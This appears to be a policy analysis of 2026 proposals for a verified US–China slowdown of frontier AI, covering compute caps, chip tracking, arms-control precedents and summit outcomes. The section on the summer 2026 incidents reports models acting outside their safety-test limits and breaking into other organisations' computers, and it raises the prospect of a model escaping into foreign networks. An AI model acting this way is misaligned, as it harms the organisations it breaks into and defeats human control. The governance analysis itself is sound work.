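Agreeing on the danger sign is hard because AI tests are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer every question about viruses and still be unable to help a novice make one. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether novices can make a biological weapon with a model's help.

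Even if a test is good, both sides must trust whoever runs it. The most sensitive tests require security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models built in its own country. The United States and China would then each depend on their own findings to trigger a pause. The leading country would also usually see the danger sign first, when it had the most to lose by admitting it.

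### Limits that apply from the start

Some proposals would take effect before any danger sign appears. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. The limit would be crude, since it would also slow AI for hospitals and translators, but large new power supplies are hard to hide.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines "Plan A", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified US–China deal that would ban very rapid progress driven by automated research. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their methods, while those that serve customers could stay private.

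The most restrictive plan comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies were already doing in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

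The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because a limit on computation alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval.

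The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which might take decades. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions first, then any other measures members chose to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready for this, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

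| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | None | None yet, only tools for pacing | Nobody yet | None |
| Amodei, September | None, as the first step begins now | A pace agreed among democracies, then with other states | Evaluators inside each company | None unless governments make the steps compulsory |
| Amodei, November | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it can help improve later models | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Government can block training or release |
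| Scholefield and colleagues | Institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | Development of that model pauses | AI safety institutes | Each country enforces the pause |
| Scher and colleagues | None | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ban on some research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

Scher and colleagues also give the best argument against waiting for a danger sign. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a treaty may take effect only after someone has built a dangerous one. Governments would then have to control how people use that model as well as how companies train new ones, which means monitoring far more computers. The case for waiting is that governments might sign a treaty that restricts nothing at first, while there is currently almost no chance they would sign a ban on models that companies already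 sell.

### How could each side check?

No single method of verification is enough, because each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Who owns new chips | Chips sold before tracking began, or smuggled since |
| Satellite and infrared images, electricity records | Where the large data centres are | What the chips inside are doing, and small sites |
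| Reports from cloud companies | Customers renting enough computing power for a large training run | Developers that own their data centres |
| Inspectors inside data centres | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | People too loyal or too frightened to talk |

Most plans rely on counting chips, because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips too, since a country could hide a tiny share of the world's total and still have enough for a dangerous training run. Owners can't be expected to declare their chips voluntarily, because each government would assume that the other was hiding some.

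The MIRI draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one cluster would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it poses little danger alone. Fifty linked clusters could reach it in a month, though in practice linking distant sites slows the work. Developers are getting better at linking them, so inspectors would need to look for suspicious connections between sites as well as large buildings.

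Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A company that uses thousands of AI agents to invent better algorithms is running existing models, as it would for paying customers, so a monitor that looks only for training would miss this work. This makes Amodei's waiting period particularly hard to verify between countries. An evaluator inside the company could check its internal records to see which model its researchers were using, but satellite images wouldn't show this. China would have to accept foreign evaluators in its laboratories, or trust American evaluators and offer something similar in return.

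Registers and inspections could begin soon, but chips that report their own location or detect forbidden uses need more research. Scholefield and colleagues warn that companies might have to modify or replace their existing chips. For now, inspectors with physical access would be the most reliable check, but they would also be the most likely to learn secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

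Interviews could be more useful than they sound. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If several hundred of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, an intelligence agency would probably notice.

### How much certainty did arms control need?

Governments have signed many arms treaties without being sure of catching every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed the more practical standard that each side should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other any benefit from it.

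Arms control agreements have often limited what each side could detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1972 the two superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both sides then fitted missiles with several warheads each. Limiting AI chips but not research would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems with the same chips.

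More intrusive checks became possible when political relations improved. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched what came out of its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The convention that banned them in 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on using AI to develop such weapons would also be easy to break in secret, because a few people with a model can do the work in an ordinary laboratory. Such a ban would be a good place to start talks, but it would do little to show that either side could be trusted with a larger agreement.

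The Chemical Weapons Convention did better by requiring routine inspections and letting any member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. No member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. Demanding a challenge inspection would openly accuse another member of breaking the treaty, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser, so an AI treaty should rely mainly on routine inspections.

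A small violation could matter more for AI than for nuclear missiles. A country that hides 1% of its warheads gains very little if its rival has thousands. Suppose a country declares a million AI chips and hides another 10,000. At the speed assumed earlier, the hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days and 10²⁶ in under eight months. They would use about 15 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Inspectors would need to detect violations that are a much smaller share of the total for chips than for warheads, but they would have months to do it if the forbidden model had to be very large. Pacing needs less certainty than a long ban, because a country that cheats to get a few months ahead gains less if its rivals are still working at the frontier than if they have stopped.

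### The fear of cheating

The most common objection is that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Chinese officials have reason to suspect the same of the United States, where most of the advanced chips are located and presidents often abandon their predecessors' agreements. Verification has to satisfy both governments, so Scher and colleagues would support each government's own intelligence-gathering instead of asking it to trust a neutral inspector. They still list secret state projects among the ways their agreement could fail, and say it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

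China might not sign at all. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also expressed suspicion of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, which came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Amodei faces a similar charge of regulatory capture at home, but critics in China suspect that the United States would benefit as well as Anthropic.

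Amodei's language about China doesn't make an agreement easier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. That study was about voters, and governments have often negotiated with countries they insult, so the content of the offer probably matters more than its tone.

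Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume, and points out that some of the people caught in the race are warning of a huge, imminent risk. The point is strong for American companies, whose leaders could meet in one room if their government protected them from competition law. It is much weaker for the two governments, which have armies and spies to consider.

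### What would happen to the American lead?

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, while Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would. Both can be right, because the gap between countries stays the same if they all slow down in proportion, but disappears if they must all stop at the same ceiling, which the followers eventually reach.

A third possibility is that the United States slows down alone, but it can do so only until China catches up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take about six months. *The scramble*, a post on how a government might respond to recursive self-improvement, predicts that among the first questions a president would ask are how large the lead is and how long China would need to close it. Nobody outside the laboratories and intelligence agencies can answer these questions with much confidence.

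In Li Gan's model of racing labs, a rule applied to all the labs cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but only to 47% if it could delay them by at most 12 months. A country that slows its own labs while a foreign rival is a year behind faces much the same limit. A verified agreement with the rival would remove that limit, so if these illustrative figures are roughly right, most of the benefit of slowing down depends on including other countries.

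Amodei wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his November case: America has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. To Beijing, this looks like an invitation to accept second place permanently, as Japan was asked to do with battleships. But China would get something in return, because the trailing country has the most to fear from a race it expects to lose.

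The value of the lead is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't by itself bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. This argument is persuasive for a lead of a few months in today's models, but less so if AI soon automates its own research, because a few months could then matter far more.

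Lifland would have the United States give up some of its lead by pausing AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A two-month pause would use up a third of a six-month lead, which is a lot to give up for a signal that China might see as a trick.

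### Using the extra time

Slowing down reduces risk only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause would have been nearly useless in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so he believes even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger.

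Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States therefore needs a deal with China. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but still might not be enough. They are also sceptical of plans to have AI do the alignment research, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and those that could may be too dangerous to trust. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and these disagreements about it affect how long a slowdown should last more than whether it would help.

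In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes restraining AI development from making progress on safety and from evaluating risk better. An agreement could require all three, for example by making companies use some of the computing power freed by the slowdown for safety research. Kokotajlo's plan would have frontier training centres publish their alignment methods so researchers everywhere could build on them. If companies instead used the slowdown to stockpile chips, AI could advance suddenly when the limits ended. Limiting new data centres would prevent much of that.

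Slowing AI down could also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slower pace could mean the same for other families. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which reduces the loss, but some cures may depend on the more general models they would ban.

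### Power in few hands

Enforcing a slowdown would give governments new powers over companies and researchers. The MIRI draft provides for tracking large numbers of chips, restricting what scientists may study and questioning them about their work. Its limit of 16 H100s would also bring some university laboratories under supervision. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

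Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and controls shared between countries. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could control the first superintelligence. This argument is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

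Milder plans need fewer government powers, since a waiting period applies to a handful of companies and a conditional treaty mostly to their largest models. But Amodei would also let the government block training runs, and in his November essay he asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature, though he would rather have the government make them than the companies.

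Most of the world would have no say in a deal between two governments, or in one among rich democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a central role in setting the standards for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would take longer to create, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let it halt their projects. It would be more realistic for the countries with frontier developers to set the limits and give the others access to incident reports and inspection results, so that they could at least see whether the two powers were keeping their promises.

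## Why have compromises been hard to reach?

No government has signed any of the plans for a joint slowdown. Governments have met repeatedly since 2023 to discuss AI safety, but nearly all their agreements are non-binding statements of intent.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main result | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, England, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
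| Seoul, May 2024 | Promises by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks, and a ministers' statement on cooperation | The companies, one of them Chinese, and 27 countries and the EU, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, but not the US or the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK |

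About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but by then the subject had moved from catastrophic harm to access and growth. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech there, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

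Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report there, but its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in May 2027.

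Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed the organization in 2025 and wants it to help countries cooperate on innovation. In June, 34 other countries had already joined the United States in a US-led statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Governments can now choose among American, Chinese and UN forums, none of which has set a limit on frontier developers.

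### What did Trump and Xi agree?

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The Washington summit in September produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel through which each country could tell the other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announces both and says the next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in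 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Reports of the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, conflict. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the US and China would share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this exchange. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control,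 but the only new joint commitment is to draft an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a declaration on the day of the meeting. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and don't mention AI.

Bessent gave a more ambitious account the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a much weaker source, reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", which may be a loose description of the same understanding.

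| Reported result | Who reported it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI (September) | The White House | Firm, but it commits neither side to any rule |
| A channel for incidents (September) | Both governments | Firm, but with no public definition of an incident |
| Sharing of testing methods (November) | Bessent, before the meeting | An expectation, absent from the Chinese account |
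| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent, after the meeting | One government's word, absent from the Chinese account |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | BigGo Finance | Unconfirmed |

There is good reason to wait for China to confirm Bessent's claim. After the May summit, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, but Chinese statements confirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). China did accept a narrower version of the military promise in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement covering all major military operations would go much further, but would still put no duty on companies that build frontier models.

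### Three ways a bargain can fail

A bargain can fail because the parties don't share an aim, can't agree how to divide the costs, or don't believe each other's promises. Suppose a joint safety rule would cost the leading country 60 and the country behind it 20. If both obey, each gets whatever it thinks the prevented harm is worth. If one cheats, the other still pays its costs but gets no benefit.

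| Situation | Leader's result | Follower's result | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader values the prevented harm at 5 and the follower at 50 | −55 | +30 | Evidence about the risk |
| Both value it at 50 | −10 | +30 | A payment of 10 to 30 to the leader |
| Both value it at 50 and the follower pays 20, but each sees a 25% chance that the other will cheat | −2.5 | −2.5 | Verification |

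When the leader thinks the risk is small, it would need a payment of more than 55, but the follower would offer at most 30, so no payment is acceptable to both. Once both take the risk seriously, a payment of 20 leaves each of them 10 better off. That gain disappears if they expect too much cheating, and inspections could restore it by bringing the expected chance of cheating below 20%. Inspections don't address the first obstacle, a government's disbelief in the danger.

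### Disagreement about the aim

Trump's public position is closest to the first row. On the day of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI must always stay under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management but opposed global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

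Disagreement about the size of the risk can't explain why the United States and China did not agree on limits for frontier models before Trump returned to office. Both had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, and the Biden administration took that danger seriously and had more than 14 months after Bletchley to negotiate. A shared belief in the danger was clearly not enough to produce a bargain, though it may be necessary for one.

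Governments also disagree about which risks matter most. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. For a country with no large data centres, being left out of the AI economy may well seem a more immediate danger than a rogue model.

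However, different priorities can also make a deal easier, because each side can give up what it values less. A country that mainly wants access to AI might accept testing rules in return for computing power, which is the premise of the benefit-sharing plans. Governments can also agree on one narrow danger without ranking all the others, as Xi and Biden did with nuclear weapons. The broad summits made such narrow agreements harder by covering jobs, the environment, child safety and catastrophic risk in the same text.

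A deeper disagreement is over who should make the rules. Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. This objection would apply to an international body that certified national regulators, even if the evidence of danger were convincing. It would matter less for an agreement that two governments each enforced at home.

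More evidence should still help, and the UN panel exists to provide it. The main difficulty, as the panel warns, is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

### Who would give up more?

The United States has much more computing power than China, so a common ceiling on computing power would restrict American developers first. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report.

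Other rules would hurt China more. American companies keep most of their frontier models closed, while China is trying to win users around the world with cheap open-weight models, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) explains. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would therefore fall mainly on Chinese companies. Each government has a reason to prefer the limits that restrict the other, and a fair deal would probably have to combine both kinds.

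A country's position in the AI race does not fully explain its response to proposals to slow down. If it did, China would welcome any American offer to do so, but its foreign ministry responded to Dario Amodei's September essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Competitive position does not explain the leading companies' views well either, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for cooperation with China on safety.

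A big lead can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, as it does in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. Trump says the United States is ahead of China and everyone else, but also that regulation could let China overtake it. Both claims can be true only if the lead is fragile. If American officials became convinced that their advantage in computing power would last for years, they would probably be more willing to accept a short delay for testing.

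### Trade and chips at the same table

Trade disputes can prevent an AI agreement, or give one side something to offer in exchange for one. The Shenzhen meeting supports the first possibility. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips. The new restrictions may have discouraged Xi from offering anything on AI, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, and Trump's opposition to global rules would have limited the result anyway.

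The September meeting suggests that trade talks can also make agreement on AI easier. Chinese and American officials held their AI talks as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng handled both subjects. The incident channel came out of that process. Trade gave both governments a reason to keep meeting, and officials who already knew each other could add AI to the agenda.

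Negotiating trade separately from AI has not produced a bargain either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade boards planned in May covered "non-sensitive goods" and left AI, advanced semiconductors and export controls "outside the room". This protected trade in soybeans and consumer goods from the harder disputes, but neither side could offer a concession on trade in return for one on AI.

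Chips would be the most natural concession for the United States to offer China, but it may have less to offer than it thinks. Bessent says that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own supply. If so, selling more H200s would secure very little cooperation. Selling better chips might secure more, but it would also reduce the American lead.

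The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which gives both governments a deadline for tariffs. AI safety has no such deadline, so negotiators who run short of time can easily leave it for the next meeting.

### Would the promises last?

Distrust between the United States and China gets much of the blame for the lack of agreement. The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy the abilities of American models, while China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the September talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. An official who believes this will see a proposed safety rule as a US attempt to win the race through regulation.

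But friendly governments have also failed to agree. The United States and Britain share some of their most sensitive intelligence and have tested models together, yet they have no binding agreement on frontier safety. Distrust also did not prevent the leaders of China, Russia and the United States from promising a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen. Distrust matters most when a promise requires a significant sacrifice and is hard to check. So far neither the United States nor China has offered the other a limit on its own frontier developers that would require such a sacrifice, so talks have ended before verification could become the obstacle.

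Domestic politics makes American promises less reliable. A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, just as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that the United States would still honor an agreement after a new president takes office in 2029.

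Opposition in Congress doesn't explain the results of 2026. Trump could have accepted a modest limit on his own authority and chose not to, so the disagreement was about the aim. Xi faces no opposition parties or independent legislature, yet China has still not offered a verifiable limit on its developers. Domestic vetoes will matter more if an American president wants a serious deal and has to persuade the Senate. For now, they are a reason to put some commitments into domestic law, because the United States could then drop those commitments only if Congress repealed the statute.

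AI may also change too quickly for negotiators to keep up. The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The next session of the UN dialogue is ten months after the first, and at these rates agents would by then handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long. A detailed agreement based on what models can do in July could be out of date before delegates meet again.

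In Paris, the United States and Britain objected to the content of a statement that set no technical limits, so the speed of AI progress is a poor explanation for their refusal to sign. Governments can also move fairly quickly when they want to. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May and agreed on an incident channel in September. That channel will not become obsolete when models improve, because it doesn't depend on a particular test or amount of computation. Agreements that do set technical limits could let members update those limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol does.

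### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change anything?

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers acted outside the limits of their safety tests, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The developers included American companies and at least one Chinese company, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). This made it harder for either the American or the Chinese government to treat loss of control as only the other country's problem.

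The incidents probably influenced the September summit, but they didn't start the talks. Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, and the most serious incidents came in July. The incidents probably did contribute to a US proposal, made before the summit, for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent made that system a priority.

In the ABC News article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the two leaders only needed "to create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatened both countries. By that standard, the September summit was a modest success. The Business Times reported that it was also the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

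There is much less evidence that either leader changed his position. Trump opposed new restrictions in September and global regulation in November. Xi's appeals for human control resemble his Shanghai speech of 17 July, in which he called for shared rules and technical standards. He gave that speech before OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident. AI executives moved further than either president, but their requests for a slower pace have not yet become government policy.

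Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the incident channel useful without settling their larger disagreements. They would need to name an office in each country that is staffed at all hours, define which incidents require a call, and set a reporting deadline, perhaps the 72 hours that New York gives developers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Until the two governments decide this, an official who learns that a model has escaped into foreign networks will have to guess whether to call, and may stay silent for fear of embarrassing the government or helping a rival.
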